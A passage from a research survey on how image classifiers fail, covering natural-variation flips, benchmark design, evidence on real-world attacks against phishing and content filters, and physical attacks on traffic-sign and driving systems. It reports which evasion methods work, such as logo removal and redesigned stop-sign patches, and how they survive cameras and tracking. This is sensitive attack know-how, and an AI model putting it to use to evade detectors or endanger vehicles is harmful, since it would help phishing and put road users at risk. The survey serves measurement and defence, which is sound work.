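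These models write out their reasoning before they answer, so a small difference can grow. In one example, Qwen3-VL-8B produced identical text for two nearly identical robot pictures until it wrote "a" for one and "another" for the other. It then reached different conclusions. Texts usually diverge where the two most likely continuations have similar probabilities. In the two open models, the gap between those probabilities was less than 0.3 at 93.0% of the points where the texts diverged, compared with 11.7% of other points.

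The evidence on whether the questions themselves are borderline is more mixed. Of the 41 questions on which GPT-5.5's answer flipped, 31 also flipped Qwen3-VL-8B's answer, which suggests that some questions are difficult for many models. But a model's confidence on the unaltered picture barely predicted whether its answer would flip. Rosenfeld and colleagues likewise saw the probability of an answer swing widely after a shift of a few pixels, rather than stay near 50%.

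### Corruptions and collections of hard images

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018) describes ImageNet-C, which tests a wider range of conditions. It applies 15 kinds of software-generated corruption, including noise, blur and weather effects, to the ImageNet validation images at five levels of severity. The corruptions are not selected to fool a particular network, but many are large. Fog, for example, can hide much of an object.

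The main ImageNet-C score divides a network's errors by those of AlexNet, an older network, so it does not give the network's failure rate in use. A score of 60% means the network made 60% as many errors as AlexNet. A companion test, ImageNet-P, counts how often a network's label changes between consecutive frames of a gradually altered picture. According to *Robustness properties of Facebook's ResNeXt WSL models* (2019), the main ImageNet-P score is also relative to AlexNet. If AlexNet's label changed between 10% of consecutive frames and a new network's between 5%, the new network would score 50%.

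Even the raw error rates would need to be weighted by an operational profile, because the benchmark includes equal numbers of images for each corruption and severity. The corruptions also differ in how well resistance to them predicts stability on real video. Gu and colleagues found that, across 24 trained models, stability between video frames correlated at 0.93 with resistance to brightness changes, 0.65 with resistance to Gaussian noise and −0.10 with resistance to pixelation. Of the proxies they tried, resistance to small shifts had the highest correlation, at 0.97. A developer without suitable video could therefore learn more from testing shifts and colour changes than from an average over many corruptions.

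ImageNet-A's images are unaltered photographs, but they can't be used to measure how often networks misclassify such photographs, because they were selected for causing errors. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues built the collection for *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019) by gathering photographs and deleting those that a pair of ResNet-50 networks classified correctly. For dragonflies, they started with 81,413 photographs. The networks' filter left 8,925, a second filter for variety left 1,452, and people chose 80 of those. A DenseNet-121 network that wasn't used in the selection classified only about 2% of the finished collection correctly, while ordinary classifiers usually score at least 90% on standard images of the same classes.

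The 2% figure shows that different networks share weaknesses, but it doesn't measure how common such photographs are, because the photographs were selected for having already been misclassified by a network. The 11% that remained after filtering (8,925 of 81,413) isn't a usable error rate either. The filter also removed photographs for which either network gave the right class more than 15% confidence, and some of the remaining photographs may have been mislabeled, since website users supplied the labels and the researchers had not yet checked them.

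These images are unaltered photographs, so they are not adversarial inputs either. Hendrycks and colleagues measured the difference between the collection and ordinary ImageNet images with a standard statistical distance between sets of pictures. The distance was about 50, compared with 0.99 between ImageNet's own validation and test sets.

### How much ordinary error resembles adversarial error

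Very few of the flips between video frames fall within the usual adversarial limit. Gu and colleagues measured the largest change to any pixel in 10,000 pairs of frames 66 milliseconds apart. On a scale of 0 to 255, the average was 213, while the usual adversarial limit was 16. Only 1.6% of all pairs were within that limit, as were less than 0.01% of the pairs in which the second frame got a wrong label. If those pairs came from the same 10,000, none of them was within the limit.

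This distance exaggerates how different the frames look. If a black object on a white background moves by one pixel, the pixels along its edge change by 255, although a person may see no difference. The result therefore shows that ordinary flips are rarely adversarial inputs by the standard measure, but not that flips and adversarial inputs have different causes.

There is some evidence that errors from ordinary variation and errors from attacks share a cause. In the webcam experiment, the wrong labels from camera noise correlated with those from two standard attacks, which suggests that both pushed the image across nearby decision boundaries. As with attacks, people can't see why a small shift should change the label.

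Defences against attacks do little to reduce errors under ordinary variation. Shankar and colleagues found that adversarial training gave an improvement of about 3% over models of similar accuracy, and Gu and colleagues found no training method that helped every network. Engstrom and colleagues concluded that resistance to pixel changes is largely independent of resistance to rotations and shifts. Adversarial training reduced accuracy on ImageNet-A. High robust accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a classifier will be stable in ordinary use.

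Larger shifts in the data usually cause more errors than small changes. When Gu and colleagues tested ImageNet networks on YouTube frames without further training, accuracy fell by an average of 27%, compared with about 3% between neighbouring frames. Shankar and colleagues found that training a ResNet-50 on the relevant video frames raised its accuracy by 13 points on one dataset and 34 on the other, though some of the gain came from learning the new list of classes. With the same training, the accuracy lost on the worst neighbouring frame stayed at about 15 points on the first dataset and fell from 13.2 to 9.4 on the second.

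Errors on unaltered images also outnumber the errors that small changes add. DINOv2 mislabels 15.9% of the ImageNet sample before any shift. A random one-pixel shift changes 2.4% of its predicted labels, and some of those changes may be corrections. For a classifier like this, improving accuracy on typical images would prevent more errors than making its predictions perfectly stable under one-pixel shifts.

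These proportions come from benchmarks, and none of the studies used records from a deployed medical, driving or inspection system. The closest substitute is the set of medical and robot images that Jung and colleagues altered in software. In repeated random trials, simulated lens smudges changed the answer at least once for 15.4% of robot questions with Qwen3-VL-8B and 27.0% with Gemma-3-12B. Rotating medical images by 1.5 to 4 degrees did so for 57.3% and 63.0% of questions, respectively. The medical figures are not error rates per scan, because they count every question whose answer changed at least once and exclude questions that a model could answer without seeing the image.

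An operator could collect better evidence without labelling every image. If an inspection line photographs each part twice and the classifier gives the two images different labels, at least one label must be wrong. If this happens for 50 of 10,000 parts, at least 50 of the 20,000 classifications, or 0.25%, are errors. This count excludes parts that get the same wrong label twice, so the operator would still need people to check a random sample of the pairs with matching labels.

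## Establishing whether attackers send adversarial inputs

Attackers alter inputs to get them past deployed classifiers, but in the documented cases they mostly make large, visible changes, such as blurring a company's logo. Researchers have looked for attacks that use small computed changes, like those from a gradient search, and have found no evidence of them. However, even if such attacks were common, they would probably not show up in the available records.

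### What an attack rate counts

The attack rate includes only malicious inputs that someone has altered to make the system err. A phishing page, which imitates a real company's website to steal passwords, is malicious even if its maker never thought about detectors. It counts only if the maker changed something to get past a detector. Failed attempts also count, because the success rate is a separate number.

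The direct way to measure an attack rate is to draw a random sample of all inputs, have people label them, and work out which ones somebody altered to cause an error. The sample must be large, because if one input in 1,000 is an attack, 100,000 inputs will contain only about 100. Checking only the inputs that a detector has flagged or is unsure about takes much less work, but it leaves out the attacks that fooled the detector completely.

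Suppose a detector handles a million web pages a month. It blocks 10,000, sends 9,000 to human reviewers and passes 981,000. Reviewing the 9,000 reveals nothing about the pages that passed. If people also checked 3,000 randomly chosen passed pages and found no phishing, then by the 3/n rule, they could be 95% confident that less than 0.1% of passed pages were phishing, which could still mean up to 981 pages a month.

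The attack rate also depends on where in the system one measures it. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) describes Facebook's spam detector, which has several layers. The first layers block attacks on a large scale, and few events reach the deep-learning model at the end. If 1% of incoming events were attacks, and the early layers stopped 99% of the attacks and nothing else, attacks would make up only about 0.01% of the events reaching the last layer.

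### What an empty incident record shows

Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, and found no real incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or involved gradient calculations. They presented this result in February 2023, so it doesn't cover later entries. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on detecting network intrusions, repeats that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to hide an intrusion, but it cites Apruzzese and colleagues for this, so it isn't independent evidence.

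*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) reports that the database held at least 1,130 incidents by the end of 2024. Journalists, users and researchers submit the incidents, which include harms such as discrimination and misinformation as well as security failures. An attack appears in the database only if someone notices the error, recognises that it was caused deliberately and makes it public. A company that discovers a weakness in its own spam filter has little reason to publicise it.

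If few attacks become public, an empty record is weak evidence that attacks are rare. Suppose each attack has a chance d of reaching the database with a correct description. By the same reasoning as the 3/n rule, an empty record then suggests, with 95% confidence, that there were fewer than about 3/d independent attacks. That limit is about 30 if one attack in ten reaches the database this way, and about 30,000 if one in 10,000 does. Nobody knows d, but it is probably lowest for changes that people can't see.

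### Pages that a working detector doubted

A system in daily use provides better evidence. Apruzzese and colleagues obtained data from a cybersecurity company that uses deep learning to detect phishing pages. In July 2022, about 9,000 pages went to experts for checking because the detector's classifications were uncertain, meaning the pages lay close to its decision boundary. The vast majority of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. Apruzzese and colleagues attribute most of the detector's failures to "natural" changes that its developers could not have predicted.

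Two researchers then examined 100 pages by hand and tried to infer how each had confused the detector. The most common explanations were a change in the style of the company's name (25 pages), a blurred logo (23) and cropping (20). The counts for all 11 explanations add up to 147, so some pages must have had more than one. Security experts have known about these techniques for decades.

None of the 11 explanations was a small computed change, but the researchers were unlikely to find one because they inspected the pages by eye, and people usually can't see such changes. They also had only the pages that the detector couldn't classify confidently. *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) describes how one commercial detector selects pages for review. The detector measures how closely a page resembles those of known brands, then treats the page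 as phishing if its confidence is high and as harmless if its confidence is low. Only pages in between go to reviewers, so they would never see a page that an attack had moved from high to low confidence.

Even the visible tricks may not have been deliberate. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) reused these pages in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* and point out that confirming an attacker's strategy would require asking the attacker. Apruzzese and colleagues allow that some real attackers may compute gradients, but write, "We cannot prove it (yet)".

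### Failures on 451,000 phishing sites

For *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025) avoided the limits of a review queue by starting from pages that others had reported. They took 15.7 million phishing addresses from the Anti-Phishing Working Group, which collects reports from security companies, banks and internet providers. Their crawler opened 6.1 million of these. After removing error pages and limiting the number of similar ones, they had 451,514 pages imitating 270 brands.

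Ji and colleagues tested seven published phishing detection models, and all of them performed worse than their developers had reported. They put the drop from curated datasets to real pages at 20.7%. Even for brands the models had learned, six of them missed an average of 38.6% of the phishing pages.

Much of this had nothing to do with evasion. One model, Phishpedia, compares the logo on a page with a stored list of logos. Adding newer logos to the list raised its detection rate for learned brands from 74.5% to 88.0%. The rate fell to 70.5% when the test also included brands it had not learned.

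Ji and colleagues examined 6,000 missed pages by hand, 1,000 for each of six models, to find out why the models failed. For the four models that rely on logos, they attributed 35% to 76% of the failures to visible differences, such as a missing logo, different colours or a pop-up window. The most common visible difference among Phishpedia's failures was an outdated logo (19.4%), which an attacker could easily use by accident, for example by copying an old page.

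In the remaining failures, the logo looked much like the real one. Ji and colleagues suggest that attackers may be adjusting some logos to score just below the detection threshold. For Phishpedia, 190 of 206 such logos scored between 0.6 and the threshold of 0.83. But every missed logo scores below the threshold, and a good imitation will score fairly close to it even if no one adjusted it. A better test would include the pages the model caught. If attackers were adjusting their logos, there should be unusually many scores just below 0.83 and unusually few just above it.

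The attackers may also never have encountered these models, since Ji and colleagues chose ones with public research code. The 6,000 failures are good evidence of what makes such models miss phishing pages, but they can't show how many of the pages attackers had altered to evade the models.

### Whether people fall for evasive pages

A phishing page has to deceive a person as well as a detector. Yuan, Hao and colleagues showed screenshots of real and phishing pages to two groups of 235 people. The first group recognised 51% of ordinary phishing pages. The second recognised 63% of the evasive pages that came from the company's detector. The second group also saw pages that the researchers had altered to evade their own detector, and recognised 85% of those with added typing errors but only 50% to 56% of those with other changes, such as a new background image.

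Participants knew the study was about phishing, so people who aren't expecting phishing would probably recognise fewer pages. The screenshots also left out the web address, which might have helped participants spot phishing. Draganovic and colleagues, by contrast, did not tell their 126 participants that phishing was the subject. Some well-made evasive pages deceived most of them, even IT experts, but most easily recognised others.

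These results help explain which changes are worth making. In a separate experiment, Ji and colleagues altered the logos on copies of real pages from 110 brands and gave the copies imitation addresses. The table shows how many copies got past Phishpedia, and that number multiplied by the share of phishing pages that people failed to recognise. That share is 37% for visible changes, based on the evasive pages found on the web, and 49% for the other rows, based on the ordinary phishing pages.

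| Change to the logo | Got past Phishpedia | Not recognised by people | Deceived both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.3% | 49% | 16% |
| Small computed changes | 41.3% | 49% | 20% |
| Visible changes, all 13 types | 47.0% | 37% | 17% |
| Logo removed (one of the 13) | 88.6% | 37% | 33% |

This rough illustration combines results for different pages. It assumes that people never notice a small computed change and that they recognise a page without a logo as often as other evasive pages. Ji and colleagues also calculated the small changes using one model and tested them on others, so an attacker with direct access to the detector might have more success with such changes. Still, on these figures an attacker would gain more by removing the logo than by calculating a subtle change to it.

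### Prohibited images

*Stealthy Porn* (Yuan, Tang and colleagues, 2019), a study of sexual advertising, comes closer to measuring an attack rate. The researchers downloaded about 4.04 million images from two Chinese social platforms and found just over 4,000 advertisements, or about one image in 1,000, that someone had altered to evade content filters. The changes included plainly visible noise and blurring. Each of these images got past at least one of four widely used filters, and 35.6% got past all four.

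The true attack rate could be higher. The researchers' search tool found about 85% of such images, so the share online was probably nearer 1.2 in 1,000. Their count also excludes attempts that a filter blocked, and the platforms may have deleted other attacks before the search. Calculating an attack rate would require the number of images people uploaded, not the number still online.

The attacks were also not independent, since a single campaign used 1,325 of the images, about a third of the total. A sample from a month without such a campaign might give a much lower rate.

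Yahoo had published one of the four filters, so anyone could have calculated gradients for it. But the images the researchers found were visibly distorted. This suggests that access to a model isn't enough to make attackers use gradients, although the platforms may have relied on other filters.

Researchers' experiments, such as those with altered traffic signs or malware, don't count towards an attack rate. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025), for example, considers an attacker who tries random changes and keeps the best ones instead of calculating gradients. It presents this method as plausible but doesn't claim to record what attackers have done.

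### What attacks cost

Most attackers who want money will choose the working method that takes the least effort. Apruzzese and colleagues studied a 2021 contest in which teams tried to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries but was the last to submit its solution, while the third-place team needed 608 and was the first. Both relied entirely on their knowledge of the field. A real attacker might well prefer the faster method, even though it used more queries, the usual measure in research.

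Researchers seldom consider these costs. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on adversarial machine learning published at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only three gave a cost in dollars, and none included human effort.

Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection*, tried to estimate the effort needed to evade phishing detectors. They tested four types of classifier that judge a website by 30 features, such as its links and the age of its address. They counted a change that takes up to a day as one unit of effort, and one that takes several weeks as four. The classifiers were 92.7% to 96.5% accurate on unaltered data, but for all four, the median effort needed to get a detected phishing page past the classifier was only two units.

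More than 80% of the cheapest successful attacks depended on the same three features. If one cheap change flips the label for half the detected pages, the median cost can't exceed the cost of that change, however sophisticated the classifier is. To raise that cost, developers would have to remove the feature or make it harder to fake. Slow changes are rarely practical for attackers because 95% of phishing campaigns end within 72 hours, according to earlier research.

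Allagan and colleagues chose the costs themselves, and their search always finds the lowest-cost successful change, which a real attacker might miss. Their attacker needs only a general idea of which features matter, not access to the classifier's weights, scores or gradients.

Gradient attacks may not take much effort to calculate. A practitioner quoted by Apruzzese and colleagues says that optimising an adversarial example "is not the expensive part". It takes more effort to build a tool that produces many different attacks with no recognisable signature. Building one has probably become easier since 2023, because attackers can use AI programming tools like the one used to create the verifier Vibecheck.

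Lack of access can be a greater obstacle for attackers. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* points out that outsiders can't see a deployed intrusion detector's gradients, and that such detectors aren't designed to answer outsiders' queries. When an attempt fails, the attacker may not learn whether the classifier or another layer of the system stopped it. Attackers could still make adversarial inputs using a similar network and try them on the detector, but they would get little feedback on whether these worked.

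### What practitioners report

Surveys of practitioners can't measure the attack rate, because people report only the attacks they recognise. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) describes an earlier survey in which almost two-thirds of machine-learning practitioners rated security as important or very important, but 24% had not heard of any of the common attacks the researchers mentioned, including evasion (altering inputs to cause errors).

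The paper also reports that practitioners worry most about model theft and poisoning (corrupting the training data), while most research on attacks concerns evasion. It adds that cyberattacks on machine-learning systems are much more frequent than many practitioners realise. That claim covers every kind of cyberattack, so it is not evidence that adversarial inputs are common.

Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 professionals more recently for *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*. Those with education or work experience in security tended to be more concerned about attacks on machine learning, while a background in machine learning had no significant link with concern. The evidence is weak, because neither security result (p = 0.017 and p = 0.035) would remain significant after a standard correction for the six comparisons. Some participants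 were also recruited from a cybersecurity conference, where people are likely to be interested in attacks already.

### Looking for small changes

Attackers' own tools could provide more direct evidence of their methods. *Inside a Phisher's Mind*, for instance, draws on more than 2,300 phishing kits, which are ready-made packages for setting up phishing sites, to study the settings attackers use to keep security companies away from their pages. Code for calculating gradients in such a kit would be strong evidence that attackers use gradients, but researchers would have to search for it specifically.

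Investigators could also compare altered images with their originals. Many phishing pages copy a company's official logo, so an investigator can subtract the official logo from the copy to see what changed. If a tiny difference changes the detector's label, and thousands of random differences of the same size do not, someone may well have chosen it deliberately. Investigators would first have to rule out compression and resizing, which also change many pixels in regular patterns. They would need a random sample of pages that the detector passed, including the image files themselves, because screenshots may lose fine detail. Apruzzese and colleagues call for more research on the forensics of adversarial examples.

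Any measured attack rate can soon go out of date because attackers, unlike camera noise, can respond to a better classifier by switching methods. In the table above, removing the logo works better than a small computed change because it gets 88.6% of pages past Phishpedia. If a better detector reduced this to 50%, only 18.5% of pages would deceive both the detector and a person, compared with 20% for small computed changes. Blocking logo removal could therefore make small computed changes more attractive, so an operator who blocks a common method should measure the attack rate again.

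## Tracing a flipped output to a system failure

An attacker who can flip a classifier's output may still fail to change what the whole system does. If the attack uses a printed sign, the pattern has to remain effective when a camera captures it, then fool the classifier for long enough to affect the brakes or steering. In published tests, most attacks designed for a classifier alone fail at one of these steps. Attacks designed for the whole system succeed far more often, and making a car detect a sign that isn't there is usually easier than hiding a real one.

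### Printing and photographing

Two studies seem to disagree about whether adversarial inputs still work after being photographed. In *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) printed altered ImageNet pictures, photographed them with a phone in ordinary indoor light, and found that many still fooled the network. In *Assessing Threat of Adversarial Examples on Deep Neural Networks*, Graese, Rozsa and Boult (2016) simulated image capture by shifting, blurring and cropping altered digits and adding noise. Their network then labelled 71% to 80% of the digits correctly, and they called adversarial inputs to text-reading systems "an academic curiosity, not a security threat."

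The main difference is how far the altered images lay beyond the decision boundary. For the sign method, Graese and colleagues used images altered by the smallest ε found to flip the label, so weakening the change even slightly could restore the original label. Kurakin and colleagues used fixed values of ε, up to 16 on the 0–255 scale, which were often larger than necessary to flip the label.

For example, the score of the linear classifier from the section on searching starts at 2 and falls by 307.2 × ε, so any ε above 0.0065 flips the label. Suppose blur removes 40% of the change. An attack with ε = 0.0066 lowers the score by only 1.22, so the label is correct again, but one with ε = 0.02 lowers it by 3.69, and the label stays wrong.

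The photographs follow the same pattern. The table shows the share of successful attacks that printing and photographing undid.

| ε (out of 255) | Sign method (one step) | Many small steps | Many small steps towards the least likely class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 12.5% | 40.4% | 72.2% |
| 8 | 33.3% | 52.1% | 86.3% |
| 4 | 46.7% | 52.4% | 90.3% |
| 2 | 61.1% | 71.7% | 82.1% |

The attacks that work best on image files are the least likely to keep working once the images are printed and photographed. At ε = 8, the attack in the last column fooled the network on every file, but 86% of those images no longer fooled it after being photographed. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that repeated small steps produce subtler patterns, which a camera destroys more easily. Choosing only images that the network got wrong with at least 80% confidence did not help these attacks. At ε = 16, it raised the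 share that photographing undid from 40% to 60% for the attack in the middle column.

Photographing also causes errors on unaltered pictures, much as camera noise does. In the test of the sign method at ε = 16, the network mislabelled 64% of the photographs of altered pictures and 20% of the photographs of unaltered ones, so the attack added about 43 percentage points to the error rate.

Neither study's attacks accounted for the camera. An attacker can do so by averaging the loss over many simulated sizes, angles and lighting conditions during the search, a method called expectation over transformation. An attacker who did this would probably achieve higher survival rates than those from 2016.

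Systems that read only text are easier to defend, because images of ink on paper are almost entirely black and white. When Graese and colleagues turned every pixel black or white, their network labelled 99% of the adversarially altered digits correctly. This step isn't suitable for colour photographs, but in a smaller test on ImageNet pictures, simulating image capture alone restored the correct label for 63% of them.

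### Compressing an uploaded file

An attacker who uploads a file bypasses the camera, but websites often compress the pictures they receive. *How stealthy is stealthy?* (Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues, 2025) tested four attacks that need only a classifier's scores, not its gradient. Each attack altered pictures of cats until the classifier labelled them "dog". The researchers then applied JPEG compression, the only kind of processing they tested.

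They counted a picture as surviving if compression lowered the network's confidence in "dog" by less than 0.05. By this measure, 18.7% of the pictures made with their own attack, ECLIPSE, survived, as did 15.3% of those made with Square Attack, but only 2.0% and 1.3% of those made with two versions of SimBA. ECLIPSE blurs its changes and Square Attack alters whole squares, so coarse patterns again survived better than fine ones.

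These percentages may understate how many pictures the network still mislabelled. ECLIPSE stops as soon as the score for "dog" passes 0.5, and compression lowered that score by a median of 0.15. A picture whose score fell to 0.35 would not count as surviving, even if "dog" still had the highest score.

### From missed frames to a missed stop

A self-driving car bases its braking on a series of images. A detector looks for signs in each image, a tracker combines the detections over time, a planner decides what to do, and a controller operates the brakes. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested whether three published attacks on stop signs could still affect braking after all these stages.

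The researchers printed full-size altered signs, filmed them from 45 to 4 metres away, and measured how often each of four detectors missed the sign at each distance. They then made a simulated car miss the sign at those rates. Averaged over all distances, the attacks hid the sign in 5.2% to 71.2% of frames, depending on the attack and detector. Yet the car never crossed the stop line in ten runs at each common speed from 25 to 35 mph, speeds at which it also stopped reliably for an unaltered sign.

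The 71.2% overstates the effect of altering the sign, because the detector in that test, YOLO v2, missed the unaltered sign 66.4% of the time when averaged over the same distances. Beyond 20 metres, it missed the unaltered sign in every frame. Between 10 and 20 metres, it found the altered sign slightly more often than the unaltered one.

The other attacks also failed while the car was still far enough from the sign to stop. At 30 mph the car needs about 15 metres to stop, so an attack has to make the tracker lose the sign before the car gets that close. Hiding it only at 5 metres would be too late. One attack on YOLO v3 left the sign detectable in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 metres, which was easily enough for the tracker to keep it.

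Wang, Luo and colleagues then redesigned the attacks. They restricted the search to distances between the point where the detector first finds the sign and the point where the car must brake, and they gave more weight to small images of the sign because the camera records more frames of them. A sign's apparent size doubles between 40 and 20 metres and doubles again between 20 and 10, but the first doubling takes twice as long. In general, the number of frames at an apparent size s is proportional to 1/s².

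| Attack and detector | Speed | Violations, original attack | Violations, redesigned attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 on YOLO v2 | 25 mph | 0% | 100% |
| FTE on YOLO v3 | 25 mph | 0% | 40% |
| FTE on YOLO v3 | 30 mph | 0% | 100% |
| FTE on YOLO v5 | 25 mph | 0% | 10% |
| FTE on YOLO v5 | 30 mph | 0% | 80% |
| FTE on YOLO v5 | 35 mph | 0% | 100% |

The paper describes the improvement as "around 70%", which must mean percentage points because every original rate was zero. The six increases average 72 points. The 10% result needed a further adjustment to the attack, without which the car stopped every time.

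The original FTE attack caused violations in 18% of runs on average with other tracker and braking settings, and all of these violations occurred under gentle braking. An attack printed on a T-shirt to hide a pedestrian led to collisions in 47% of simulated runs before the redesign and 82% after it. The researchers report no collision rate for an ordinary T-shirt, so some of those collisions might have happened anyway.

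The simulation may also underestimate the attacks, because it dropped each detection independently. One of the trackers tested discards an object after five missed frames in a row, and another after 40. If an attack hides the sign in 60% of frames independently, the chance that the detector misses it in all 40 frames of any given run is about one in a billion. On a real road, misses probably come in long runs because neighbouring frames are similar, and a tracker would then lose the sign more often.

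### Tests on production cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested the same three attacks on four car models from leading US brands. They had no access to the cars' software, so they made the patterns using two public detectors and relied on the patterns also working on the cars. An attack counted as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it. The tests did not measure braking.

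Two car models recognise stop signs and three recognise speed limits, with one model doing both, which makes five functions to test. The researchers combined three attacks, two public detectors and these five functions, and ran each of the 30 combinations three times. The car displayed the sign every time in 28 combinations and never displayed it in the other two, which both involved stop signs on the model that recognises both kinds of sign. The attacks' success rate was therefore 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% for transfer between detectors in the original papers.

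Three runs are too few to rule out occasional success. An attack that works 63% of the time would fail three times in a row in about one case in 20. The cars also drove at only 5 mph, the limit in the rooftop car park where the tests took place. At that speed a car takes 22 seconds to cover 50 metres, compared with under 4 seconds at 30 mph. The recognition software therefore had more time to find each sign than it would at normal speeds, where the attacks might do better.

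### How sign memory changes the arithmetic

Three of the four models keep a detected sign in memory until the car passes it. To show this, the researchers held a sign in front of a parked car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past its former position. The cars still responded to the sign. An ordinary tracker would have lost it within about three seconds.

With this kind of memory, an attacker who wants to hide a sign must succeed at every moment when the car could detect and store it. An attacker who wants to fake a sign needs to succeed only once. Wang, Xie and colleagues express the two success rates as

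hiding = Π fᵢ^(m/n)

faking = 1 − Π (1 − fᵢ)^(m/n)

where fᵢ is the attack's success rate per frame in the i-th of n distance ranges. The number of detection moments is m = d/(vt), where d is the distance at which the car can first detect the sign, v is its speed, and t is the time it needs to store a detection. If the success rate is the same at every distance, p, these become pᵐ for hiding and 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ for faking.

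| Independent detection moments | Hiding, with 90% success per moment | Faking, with 10% success per moment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10% |
| 2 | 81% | 19% |
| 5 | 59% | 41% |
| 20 | 12% | 88% |

A car at 30 mph that first detects a sign at 30 metres has it in view for about 2.2 seconds. If the car needed 0.11 seconds to store a sign, it would have 20 detection moments in that time. Wang, Xie and colleagues assume two to five moments in their main illustration, because the cars could store a sign within one second, the shortest time they tested.

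The storage rule matters as much as the number of moments, and a rule that protects a car against fake signs can make real ones easier to hide. Suppose a car stored a sign only after three detections in a row. With 20 independent moments, the fake sign in the last row would succeed only 1.6% of the time, but the attack that hides a sign would succeed 98% of the time.

Applying the formulas to earlier attacks changes their ranking. One attack hid stop signs in 87.1% of frames on the detector it was designed for, but its calculated success rate against a car with memory is 45.1%. A companion attack that fakes stop signs worked in only about a third as many frames, but its calculated success rate is 87.6%.

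Memory doesn't fully explain why the attacks failed on production cars. The one model without memory resisted all six altered stop signs, and both successful attacks were on a model that has it. A simpler explanation for many of the failures is that patterns made using public detectors did not fool the cars' own detectors at all.

### Why the moments are not independent

The formulas assume that the moments are independent, which is as doubtful here as for other video frames, because the printed pattern, light and camera stay the same throughout an approach. At the extreme, all 20 moments succeed or fail together and count as one chance, which gives the results in the first row of the table. The success rate could then be anywhere from 12% to 90% for hiding and from 10% to 88% for faking.

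The production-car tests suggest strong dependence between runs, since all three runs had the same result in each of the 30 combinations. The runs used the same printed signs in similar light, so whatever made one fail or succeed probably affected the others too.

Graese and colleagues also assumed that frames are independent when they argued in 2016 that adversarial signs were a small threat to cars. They supposed that an attack fools the classifier in 10% of frames and must fool it in at least 15 of 30 frames to cause an error, and they put the chance of an error at about one in a million. The exact figure for independent frames is about one in 28 million, but if the attack succeeds or fails on all the frames together, it is one in ten. Because the estimate depends almost entirely on the assumption, a tester needs to record whole approaches to a sign and count how many end in an error.

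### Fake signs in a field test

A more recent test on production cars, which used fake signs, was much more successful. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to design 60-centimetre posters that look like street art but that detectors recognise as traffic signs. They drove two production cars past the posters ten times in each of several arrangements. The cars displayed a 5 km/h speed limit or a "Children Crossing" sign on 97% of passes. Only 21% of people who saw the pictures thought they contained a real sign, compared with 90% for actual signs.

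These posters show that a pattern made using a public detector can reliably fool commercial software, although they are not adversarial inputs in the strict sense because they are not slightly altered signs. The contrast with the 6.67% for hidden signs is consistent with the calculations for sign memory, but the cars, patterns and methods also differed.

Ma and colleagues measured the effect on driving only in simulation. The car stopped unnecessarily in all ten runs with their fake stop sign and in none of the runs with three older designs. One older design worked only within about 15 metres, which left too little time to affect the car's decision, while the new one worked from 30 metres.

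### When other parts of the car overrule the network

In many newer driving systems, a network chooses the car's path directly instead of detecting signs first. In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), Wong, Li and colleagues tested three complete driving programs in closed-loop simulation, where the car's movements determine what its camera records next. They placed printed-style patches on or beside the road without changing the programs.

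Patches designed to stop the car worked on all three programs. Patches designed to steer it off course changed the network's chosen direction in two programs, but neither car left its lane. Both programs have rules that compare the chosen direction with the GPS route and replace it if the two differ too much. When the researchers switched off these rules in one program, the car left its lane. In the other, the attack still failed, probably because the controller that turns the planned path into steering commands smoothed out the change.

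The rules did not protect against the stopping attack, because a stationary car is still on its route. A safeguard therefore has to match the failure it is meant to prevent. These results come from two locations in one simulated town. The researchers also disabled lighting effects on the patches, which made the patches easier for the camera to capture than real prints would be.

Newer planners also vary in how they respond to patches. *Off the Rails* (2026) tested one patch design on recorded driving scenes. The patches raised the share of cases with a dangerously short time to collision from 4.9% to 22.8% for the planner DiffusionDrive. They lowered the overall driving score of another planner, GTRS-Dense, by at most 3.3%, although direct changes to the pixels did substantial damage.

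The 4.9% matters because a car can drive badly without any attack. *ReasonBreak* (2026) measures how far an attacked car deviates from its expected behaviour and subtracts the deviation in an ordinary run. An attack counts as successful only if the average excess stays above a threshold for several steps in a row. This excludes brief deviations but still catches small early errors that grow as the car moves further off course.

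### Experiments on small robot cars

Physical closed-loop tests mostly use small vehicles. *Beyond Crash* (2026) describes a test in which one model car follows another that displays adversarial patches on a phone screen. The patches are meant to lead the following car to a destination the attacker has chosen.

Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, tested several attacks on robot cars that follow a track at 1 to 2 metres per second. They ran each attack ten times, with five seconds of normal driving and eight seconds under attack in each run. PGD changed the steering command by an average of 0.42, compared with 0.72 when the researchers altered the command directly.

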